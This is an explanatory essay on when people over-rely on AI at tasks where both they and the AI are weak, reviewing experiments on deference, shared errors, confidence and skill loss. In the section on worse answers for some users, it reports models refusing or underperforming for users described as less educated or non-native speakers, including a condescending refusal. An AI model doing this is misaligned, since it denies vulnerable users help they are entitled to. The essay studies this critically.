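# Relying on AI where both the user and the AI are weak

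## The claim and how to test it

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system when it is wrong, or using it for work it was not designed to do. In 2020 a US agency denied a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim because her written statement did not match her spoken account. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* attributes the mismatch to an automated translation tool, which had allegedly turned "I" into "we". A human translator noticed the swap when she later reviewed the papers, according to the news report reproduced in the database.

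This case is an example of a more general worry that people may rely on AI most for tasks they do badly themselves. If the AI is also unreliable at those tasks, its errors affect the users least able to notice them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) makes a similar claim, drawing on earlier experiments and field studies. It reports that workers rely more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI is less accurate, and that checking weakens under load and time pressure.

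Several things have to hold at once for the worry to be right, so it helps to ask about them separately:

1. Does reliance rise as competence falls?
2. Does the AI's accuracy fall on the same tasks?
3. Is the AI still better than the user's real alternative, whether that is their own judgment, a web search or a professional?
4. Can the user detect the AI's errors?

Some of these questions are easier to answer than others in the asylum case. A person who needs a translation is badly placed to check it. The tools of the time also did worse in her language. The reporter Andrew Deck said in a 2023 interview, carried by the broadcaster OPB, that they had more trouble with idiom, dialect and slang in Pashto and Dari. It is less clear what the alternative was. A human translator could have caught the pronoun error, but in September 2025 Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* described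 asylum seekers as forced onto machine translation because nobody funds enough human help. The group supplies human translators, so it has a stake in this. If the alternative was no translation at all, a tool that gets pronouns wrong might still have been worth using. On the first question, the database lists the US immigration service as the tool's alleged deployer, so the refugee may never have chosen to rely on it.

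### Reliance, and how much is too much

Reliance is acting on an AI's output or letting the AI act. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. Someone short of time may act on output they distrust. Deference is narrower than reliance and means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgment.

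Parasuraman and Riley defined the usual terms for reliance on automation in 1997. "Use" is people voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine properly. "Disuse" is underreliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the performance of the people left in charge. An agency that ran asylum statements through a translation tool without a human check could be an example of abuse.

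Underreliance is rejecting or not using the AI when it would have been right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a problem with defining overreliance and underreliance by how the answer turned out, which is that a person can follow an AI for good reasons and still be unlucky. They measure reliance as the probability that someone takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and call it excessive only if it exceeds the level that a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. They also distinguish losses from relying too much or too little overall from losses from relying the right amount but on the wrong occasions. The outcome-based definition is still better for counting who ends up with the errors, but Guo and colleagues' definition is better for judging whether the user should have behaved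 differently.

Competence also differs from self-confidence, which is a person's own estimate of how well they can do a task. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. Either estimate can be wrong. In one of their experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides, each shown for three-quarters of a second. Before starting, they expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human helper to make about 46. Yet when some participants were told afterwards that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose to have their reward depend on their own answers. The first of the four questions is therefore partly about self-knowledge. If self-confidence does not fall with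 competence, reliance may not rise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated themselves tended to underrely.

The second question is how often the tasks a user does badly are also tasks the AI does badly. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this overlap. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort every decision into one of eight patterns, according to whether the human's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. They prove that a human and an AI together do better than either alone only if one can correct the other's errors, which requires that their errors not all overlap. Some overlap is normal. In one comparison in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where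 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

### Three meanings of "weak"

If someone is weak at nearly everything they ask an AI to do, testing the claim means comparing them with more skilled people. Such a person may well rely on the AI equally for every task. If so, they get its average accuracy, and any special disadvantage must come from their difficulty in checking its answers.

A surgeon who knows no contract law is weak in one domain, so the comparison is between tasks done by the same person. Overlap between the user's weaknesses and the AI's matters most in this sense of "weak", because the surgeon can rely on the AI most for the tasks it does worst. But the surgeon probably knows that they are not a lawyer.

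People can also be weak for a time, when they are tired, drunk or distracted. Dzindolet and colleagues expected fatigue to raise reliance because effort is harder when people are tired. They cite a 1993 experiment in which people overrelied on an automated monitoring system only when they had two other tasks to do by hand. People can come to rely on automation in either of these ways without doubting themselves. A drunk driver can feel competent and still let the car steer. A tired person can also often wait until morning instead of relying on AI, but waiting wouldn't help someone who doesn't know contract law.

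### The arithmetic of relying where one is weak

The AI's accuracy averaged over all tasks is not the accuracy its users experience. What they experience is its accuracy averaged over the occasions on which they rely on it, or reliance-weighted accuracy:

reliance-weighted accuracy = mean AI accuracy + covariance(reliance, accuracy) / mean reliance

Reliance here is the chance that the user relies on the AI for a given task. The covariance is negative when people rely on the AI more for tasks where it is less accurate, and its average accuracy when they rely on it is then lower than its mean accuracy across all tasks. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumptions. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applies the same identity to surveys, where the people who answer may differ from the population. The average among those selected differs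 from the overall average by exactly the covariance between selection and the measured quantity, divided by the mean selection rate.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a similar measure, human-deployed performance, which is a model's accuracy on the questions people choose to give it. The paper shows that a better model can score worse on this measure. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic. The same user may conclude that the second can do all mathematics, and so give it single-variable calculus questions, which it gets wrong. In the paper's account, people choose questions they think the AI is good at, and the claim about weak users adds that people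 also choose questions they think they themselves are bad at.

A small example shows how much this can matter. A user faces 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar questions. Alone, they get 90% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones right, for a total of 65 correct answers. When an AI is available, they defer to it on 20% of the familiar questions and 80% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose they choose these questions at random within each kind and always accept the AI's answer.

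| | Familiar (of 50) | Unfamiliar (of 50) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| With an AI 75% accurate on both kinds | 43.5 | 34 | 77.5 |
| With an AI 95% accurate on familiar, 55% on unfamiliar | 45.5 | 26 | 71.5 |

Both AIs average 75% accuracy, but the uneven one provides about half as much benefit. Mean reliance is 50%, and the covariance between reliance and accuracy is −6 percentage points. Dividing the covariance by mean reliance gives −12 points, so the uneven AI is 63% accurate where the user relies on it. This figure depends on how reliance is divided between familiar and unfamiliar questions, not on the total amount. A cautious user who deferred on 4% of the familiar questions and 16% of the unfamiliar ones would also see 63%.

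Of the 50 answers the user takes from the uneven AI, 18.5 are wrong, and 18 of those are on unfamiliar questions. That is the pattern the worry predicts, but the user is still better off than without the AI. Deferring on unfamiliar questions hurts only if the AI scores below 40% on them, which is the user's own score. An AI that averages 75% over the two equal halves must score at least 50% on the unfamiliar half, because it can score at most 100% on the familiar one. In the table, deference does harm only when the user defers to the even AI on familiar questions, which replaces a 90% chance of being right with a 75% chance.

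A user who knew only these percentages would get the most answers right, 75, by always deferring to the uneven AI. By Guo and colleagues' standard, the person in the example therefore relies on the AI too little, even though 37% of the answers they adopt are wrong.

Whether the user should rely on the AI depends on the alternative. If an hour of searching would bring the user to 60% accuracy on the unfamiliar questions, the AI, at 55%, becomes the worse choice. If the user can consult a professional, the AI would have to be even more accurate to be the better choice.

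The example has so far assumed that the user catches none of the AI's errors, but the ability to catch them also matters. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task and succeeds at their own usual rate. A user who is right 40% of the time on unfamiliar questions would therefore gain 3.6 correct answers by catching half of the AI's 18 errors on them, and only 7.2 by catching all 18. Weak users thus gain less from each error they catch, and they also catch fewer. Catching half the errors would also lower the AI accuracy below which deference hurts from 40% to 25%.

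Deferring to AI where one is weak is often sensible, so showing that people do it is not evidence of harm. Showing that the AI gets worse on the same tasks is not enough either. The claim needs evidence on all four questions, for the same people and the same tasks as far as possible.

### Why average benefit does not settle it

Total scores alone would show that both AIs in the example help. They would not distinguish an AI that is equally good everywhere from one that fails where its user needs it. With a different mix of questions, they could also hide harm on the unfamiliar ones.

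The average result of a real study can hide a similar split. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence questions, where the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of AI help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The pooled gain of roughly ten points looks like a success, but it doesn't show that participants who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

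An average over people can mislead in the same way. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers choose how much to hand to the AI and how hard to check it. Their payoff is linear in the share they hand over, so the best choice is usually all or nothing. A small difference in checking skill can then lead one worker to delegate without checking while a slightly more skilled one keeps checking. The employer gains from the more skilled worker and may lose from the less skilled one, even if the task success rate has risen. This is a theoretical result about rational workers, so it shows that such a split is possible but not how often it occurs.

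The standard measures of reliance also leave out relevant cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies used one that checks whether people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and keep their own when the AI is wrong. This definition excludes every case where the user and the AI were both wrong to begin with. There is a good reason to exclude them, because reliance cannot be inferred when the user's first answer already matches the AI's (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025), but those are the cases in which overlap shows up. The 22 studies also seldom related their measures of reliance to expertise or task difficulty, and 20 of them recruited novices, which makes it hard to compare people who are weak at a task with people who are good at it.

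## Whether people defer to AI more when they are unsure

In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own ability to control the pumps, and to take over when they trusted it less. In 2021 Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. As the task got harder, participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm, relative to advice they thought came from other people.

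Lee and Moray measured how able the operators felt. Bogert and colleagues varied difficulty, which makes people worse at a task and usually makes them feel worse at it too, so their result can't show whether actual or perceived ability matters. The two studies therefore don't support a single finding that people rely on machines where they are weak.

### Asking for advice and handing over the decision

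Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a team-building retreat. Before planning each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. They could then choose to see advice written beforehand by GPT-4, a leading model when the experiment ran in early 2024. They chose to see it for 81% of the events.

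People who rated themselves less confident were more likely to ask the AI for advice, but self-confidence made little difference to how closely they followed it. In the paper's regression, one standard deviation more self-confidence cut the odds of asking to about a fifth, and one standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied them by about five. Once people had the advice, one standard deviation of self-confidence made a difference of only 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely their plan resembled it. More than half of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8.

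Plans written with the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, against 27% for plans written without it. But the researchers had deleted one important step from each piece of advice, and only 15% of the plans written with advice included that step, compared with 30% of those written without it. In this experiment, people who felt like weak planners were more likely to ask for help, but their self-confidence indicated little about whether they needed it. It did not predict who included the missing step. Among people who planned alone, it did not reliably predict how complete the plan was either, though there were only about 150 such plans.

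In their second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's advice or not. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The doubt that leads someone to ask an AI may therefore fade once they see the answer, when that doubt would be most useful for getting them to check it.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used tasks that, unlike planning a party, have a single right answer. In each of 30 rounds, the 240 participants either answered on their own or let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After every round, participants saw the correct answer, then rated the AI's chance of being right next time and their own confidence.

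Both ratings again affected delegation. With the other rating held constant, rating the AI 20 points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by nearly half, and feeling 20 points more confident in oneself lowered them by about a quarter. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy is the stronger influence. They are probably right, but the ranking is uncertain because the two coefficients differ by only about one standard error.

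In the same experiment, participants carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. Those who finished one task rating the AI 10 points higher started the next rating it about 3 points higher. They then revised their opinion at roughly half the speed implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. So someone who has seen a chatbot do well on familiar work, where they can judge it, may carry that good opinion into a field where they can't. Participants could correct their opinion using the right answer they saw after every round, but people with legal or medical questions usually don't get that feedback.

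### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

Deferring to an AI is often sensible, so an experimenter cannot easily tell good judgment from overreliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by asking questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. The researchers chose details too minor to be discussed much online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. Participants could decline to answer any question.

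The table shows how often people declined to answer, by saying "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | People | How the advice appeared | Declined, no payment: without AI → with AI | Declined, payment: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
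| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

The drop from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but the pattern is the same everywhere, including in experiment 4, where nobody had to ask for the advice. Across the unpaid groups, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Confidence went the other way. In experiment 2, the only one to measure it, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. (Having to rate each answer may also have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people declined in that experiment.)

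Among unpaid participants in experiment 3, access to the AI raised wrong answers from 40% of questions to 87%. About 30 points of that rise replaced "I don't know" responses, and about 17 points replaced correct answers. The 30 points fit the worry about weak users, since people took the AI's word on questions where they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. The other 17 points came from questions people would have got right without the AI, whether from memory or by a decent guess. Participants who could request advice did so on more than five of the six questions, so they were not reserving it for questions they couldn't answer.

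This is the closest direct test of people relying on an AI where both are weak, but it has two important gaps. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about confidence only after each answer, so they can't tell whether the less sure people were the ones who deferred. They also chose questions because the AI failed on them, so the results don't show how often an AI fails where its users do. That rate depends heavily on the model. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about a car in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. Someone using one of those models would probably have gained by deferring.

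### What payment changed

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone with a better than even chance of being right. Payment made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on fewer questions: 4.9 instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. With payment, those with AI access also got more questions right: 17% instead of 10% in experiment 2, 16% instead of 11% in experiment 3, and 14% instead of 7% in experiment 4. The AI gave the same answers with or without payment, so the improvement must have come from people overriding or ignoring them more often.

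But payment restored few of the "I don't know" answers among participants with the AI. It made no detectable difference to how often they declined to answer in experiment 2, and raised the rate by about 6 percentage points in experiments 3 and 4. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that the AI would weaken this effect. The results did not support the second prediction, since payment changed the rate by similar amounts with and without the AI.

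Answering was expensive by the experiment's standards. In experiment 3, paid participants with the AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents a question. Those without it got 27% right and 32% wrong, losing about half a cent. Yet answering made sense given what people believed. In experiment 2, paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, and anyone who really had a 74% chance of being right should answer. A small reward gives people a reason to be careful, but no information about which answers are wrong. Nobody has tested whether larger stakes would do more on these questions.

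### Who resisted wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Some participants had a GPT-4o chatbot beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short justification.

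In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. The average of these two rates is about 51%, so people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people working alone. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall as they faced more wrong answers.

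Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. People who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle tended to trust AI less, enjoy effortful thinking more and score higher on a two-minute reasoning test. The odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were more than four times as high with each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, and almost two-thirds lower with each standard deviation increase in reasoning score.

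However, scores on the reasoning test did not reliably predict who consulted the chatbot. There was weak evidence in the first experiment that better reasoners used it less, but none in the second. Weaker reasoners seem to have asked for help about as often as stronger ones but caught fewer of the chatbot's mistakes. This trouble detecting errors, the subject of the fourth question, can hurt weak users even if they rely on AI no more than anyone else.

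Temporary weakness had a similar effect. A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not make them consult the chatbot more (50% of puzzles, against 54% without the limit). Under the limit, they corrected only 6% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about 12 percentage points less than without it.

Shaw and Nave also tested rewards in an experiment with 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. That looks like a better result than payment produced in the film experiments, and feedback is a likely reason, because it shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes. But the rewarded group received both feedback and payment, so the experiment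 can't separate their effects. That group also did much better on a puzzle they solved without the chatbot (64% against 42%), which suggests that some of the gain came from thinking harder in general.

### Knowing little about AI

Someone may be good at a task and still be a poor judge of AI. In *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical, and report that it depends on whether a task seems to call for distinctly human qualities. A belief that AI is more capable does not appear to explain it.

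In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security scenario. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. This may be because people who know a little are impressed by AI but not yet familiar with its faults.

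Neither result shows that ignorance of AI makes people follow wrong answers in everyday use. Tully and colleagues measured how inclined people were to use AI, not whether they believed it when it was wrong. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who knew more about AI initially expected it to be slightly more accurate, but their knowledge had no reliable effect on how often they handed over a decision. For now, knowledge of AI predicts who defers much less reliably than self-confidence or belief in the particular system does.

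### Being weak without knowing it

People who overestimate themselves may rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people and hard logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from an AI that was right on four questions out of six, and then gave a final answer. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right.

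People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their score accurately. The overestimators also got fewer answers right, 45% against 61%, when copying the AI every time would have given them 67%. Of the lowest-scoring quarter, 73% overestimated their score, compared with 11% of the highest-scoring quarter. So the people with the most to gain from the AI used it least, which is the opposite of the worry that people defer to AI most where they are weak.

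The size of this effect is doubtful, because He and colleagues compared each person's estimate with their final score, after the advice. Ignoring good advice lowers that score, which makes the same estimate look like overconfidence. Some participants may have been placed in the overestimating group because they relied too little on the AI, even if they hadn't overestimated their ability beforehand. A better test would score the answers people gave before they saw the AI's.

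The experiment included four practice questions meant to change how people saw themselves. Half of the participants worked through them and were shown the right answers and an explanation of their mistakes. Their self-estimates improved, but their willingness to switch hardly changed. The switching rate went from 31% to 36% among people who had overestimated themselves, a difference that could easily be chance, and stayed just under half among those who had underestimated themselves. The improved self-estimates are also weak evidence that the practice worked, since people selected for an extreme misjudgment on one set of questions tend to be less extreme on the next.

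Chatbots may also change who is overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, published in 2026, in which people solved law-school admission problems with or without a language model. In the first, with 246 participants, those who used the model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group but still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this tendency shrank or vanished with the model. If fluent answers make everyone feel competent, people will find it harder to notice what they are bad at, and their confidence will become a poorer guide to when they need help.

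Deference therefore follows felt weakness, together with belief in the AI, and actual weakness matters mainly to the extent that people notice it.

People who notice their own weakness can adopt more wrong answers from an AI and still get more questions right overall. In the earlier example of 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar questions, the user knew which kind they were bad at and deferred to the uneven AI mostly on those. The AI was right 63% of the time when they relied on it, and they adopted 18.5 wrong answers but finished with 71.5 correct ones. A second user who is just as bad at the unfamiliar questions but doesn't realise it might defer on half of each kind. The AI would then be right 75% of the time when this user relied on it, and they would adopt only 12.5 wrong answers but finish with 70 correct ones.

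## Whether people and AI systems fail on the same questions

The film experiments can't show how often people and AI normally fail on the same questions, but a trivia tournament gives a better idea. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in nine teams over 24 matches, with two AI agents on each team. Entrants in an open competition had built the 16 agents, mostly from 2024 and early 2025 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

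Teams could rely on their agents in two ways. The first was in a "tossup", where a moderator read clues that gradually got easier and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance at the question, so teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, although 73% of the mutings came later than was best in hindsight.

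In a "bonus", the team agreed on its own answer before it saw both agents' answers, so people and AI could be compared on the same questions. Each agent's answer came with a confidence score and an explanation, and the team then decided whether to adopt one. People and agents both scored below 40% on 18% of the bonus questions. Another 45% were clearly harder for people, 11% were clearly harder for the AI, and the remaining 26% were about equally hard for both.

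The tournament's totals also give a more direct estimate of how often teams and their agents failed on the same questions. The teams' first answers were wrong 57% of the time, and in a third of those cases both of their agents were wrong too. When a team's first answer was right, both agents were wrong only 8% of the time. So the agents failed more often on the questions that teams missed, but on two-thirds of those questions at least one agent still had the right answer.

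Teams used this help well. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for an agent picked at random. Overreliance was rare. When their first answer was right, teams switched to a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time. Underreliance was more common, as teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right one from the AI.

Like the usual measures of reliance, the 1.7% leaves out teams that had no right answer of their own and adopted a wrong one. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right in 73% of these cases. Roughly 13% of all bonus answers were therefore wrong answers that an unsure team took from an AI agent. The teams lost little by this, since a wrong bonus answer simply earned no points and a team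 without an answer had nothing better to offer.

One weak team relied on its agents too much and one strong team too little, while teams of moderate skill struck the best balance, but with only nine teams this is largely anecdotal. The results by confidence are more useful, and here too teams deferred more when they felt unsure. Teams that were wrong but confident missed 17% of their chances to switch to a right answer, compared with 1% for teams that were wrong and unsure. Teams that were right but unsure gave up their answer for a wrong one in 3 of 34 cases (9%), compared with 1% for teams that were right and confident.

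These players were experts with years of practice at judging what they know, which most AI users lack. The question writers also tried to let each side's strengths make up for the other's weaknesses. The share of questions that were hard for both, 18%, therefore depends heavily on the writers' choices and is a poor guide to everyday use.

### Difficulty that people and models share

People and AI systems fail on some of the same questions partly because those questions are hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They scored each question's expected difficulty using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it. Accuracy fell markedly as expected difficulty rose, except on addition in one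 family of models.

But the models also failed on some very easy questions, so users had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. Models tuned to follow instructions declined to answer much less often than untuned models, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Their rate of declining rarely rose as the questions got harder.

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and they did not become more sceptical on hard questions to make up for the models' extra errors. Anagrams were a partial exception, because people who can't solve an anagram can still check whether the letters in an answer match.

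The models in that study are now old, but some of the same questions are still hard for newer ones. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch test puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. The answer to one is *advocaat*, and its clues describe a football coach of that name, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog, and the profession of lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle. The table shows how often three models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

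| People who solved it (of 3) | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer errors than GPT-4.1, but just over half of them were on the 43 puzzles that no person solved, compared with 36% of GPT-4.1's. Sol made only about 22 errors in all, so the exact share is uncertain. Even so, better models can fail less often everywhere while their remaining failures become more concentrated where users are weak. Someone stuck on one of those 43 puzzles would still have done better to ask Sol, which solved nearly three-quarters of them.

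On some tasks, AI systems can make too few errors to overlap much with human ones. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. These rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered straight away, and 18% when they could reason first. But with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4% of the problems, missing about two.

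How strongly human and model accuracy are correlated also depends on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 on 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation. *HUME* (2025) reports 0.52 across 19 combinations of language and text-analysis task. Shared failures may come partly from similar ways of reasoning as well as from missing knowledge. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem about cause and effect led people and 46 openly available models to make similar mistakes.

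### Subjects with little written about them

People and language models both learn from what they come across, so both tend to do badly on subjects that few people write about. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, models had to name the largest city within a certain distance of another place, and they did worse when that place was little known. In the Dutch puzzles, both models and people were more likely to find words that appeared more often in Dutch news, with a correlation of 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for the people.

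Information about recent events is also scarce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) lists questions that depend on very recent court decisions among the hardest for the 15 models it tested, because the decisions came after the models' training data ended. A person without legal training is unlikely to have heard of those decisions either. Sometimes the missing information is about the specific case, as when darkness hides the road from both the driver and the car, or when a patient doesn't mention a symptom to a chatbot.

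When little has been written about a subject, whether the user shares the AI's weakness depends on who is asking. Someone who lives in a small town that rarely appears in print would notice if an AI named the wrong nearest city, but a visitor wouldn't. Similarly, a fluent speaker of a small language can reject a bad translation, but the people who most need translations can't. If people who don't speak a language such as Greenlandic fill its Wikipedia with machine-translated articles, later models may learn from earlier models' mistakes, and few readers can correct them. It is hard to say how much this has affected the models, but the risk is greatest for languages with little other text to learn from.

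### Worse answers for some users

How well an AI answers may depend on the user as well as the question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models the same 1,817 multiple-choice questions and put a short description of the person asking before each one. They varied the person's education, country and fluency in English.

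On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers than for users with no description. The drop was largest for users described as both. On science exam questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for users described as less educated, but GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Claude refused to answer 3.6% of the time when there was no description. For less educated non-native speakers, it refused almost 11% of the time, in one case calling the subject "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

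If the AI answered everyone equally well, a person who is weak at nearly everything would get its average accuracy. Instead they get less, because it answers some questions wrongly for them that it can answer correctly for other people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes: prejudice in the training data, and training in which human raters reward answers that match what the raters already believe.

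The size of the effect in real use is unclear. The researchers used a language model to write most of the descriptions, and they acknowledge that these were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have similar information about their users. The three models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may not behave this way. The effect could also be larger in real use, because the test questions were in standard English and less fluent users might word theirs less clearly.

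### Losing a skill by handing it over

People can also become weak at a task because they use AI for it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake, first alone, then with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then alone again on new items. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, the study followed 67 people for four weeks. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study.

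About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving even as their scores fell. Such people are unlikely to notice that they need to check the AI more carefully. The researchers classed a fifth of participants as having shifted from judging for themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance.

The study measured the drop against participants' own earlier scores, so boredom or harder items may explain part of it. It also used only about 50 news items, and its participants came from the United States and Britain. According to MIT News's summary of a 2025 colonoscopy study, doctors who used AI also became worse at detecting cancer on their own.

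Skill loss makes the user less accurate but does not by itself make the AI less accurate, so relying on the AI can look more sensible than before. In the earlier example with 50 familiar questions, a user who was right 90% of the time did worse by deferring to an AI that was right 75% of the time. If that user's accuracy fell to 70%, deferring would produce more correct answers, but only because the user had lost skill. The user would also find it harder to catch the AI's mistakes on those questions.

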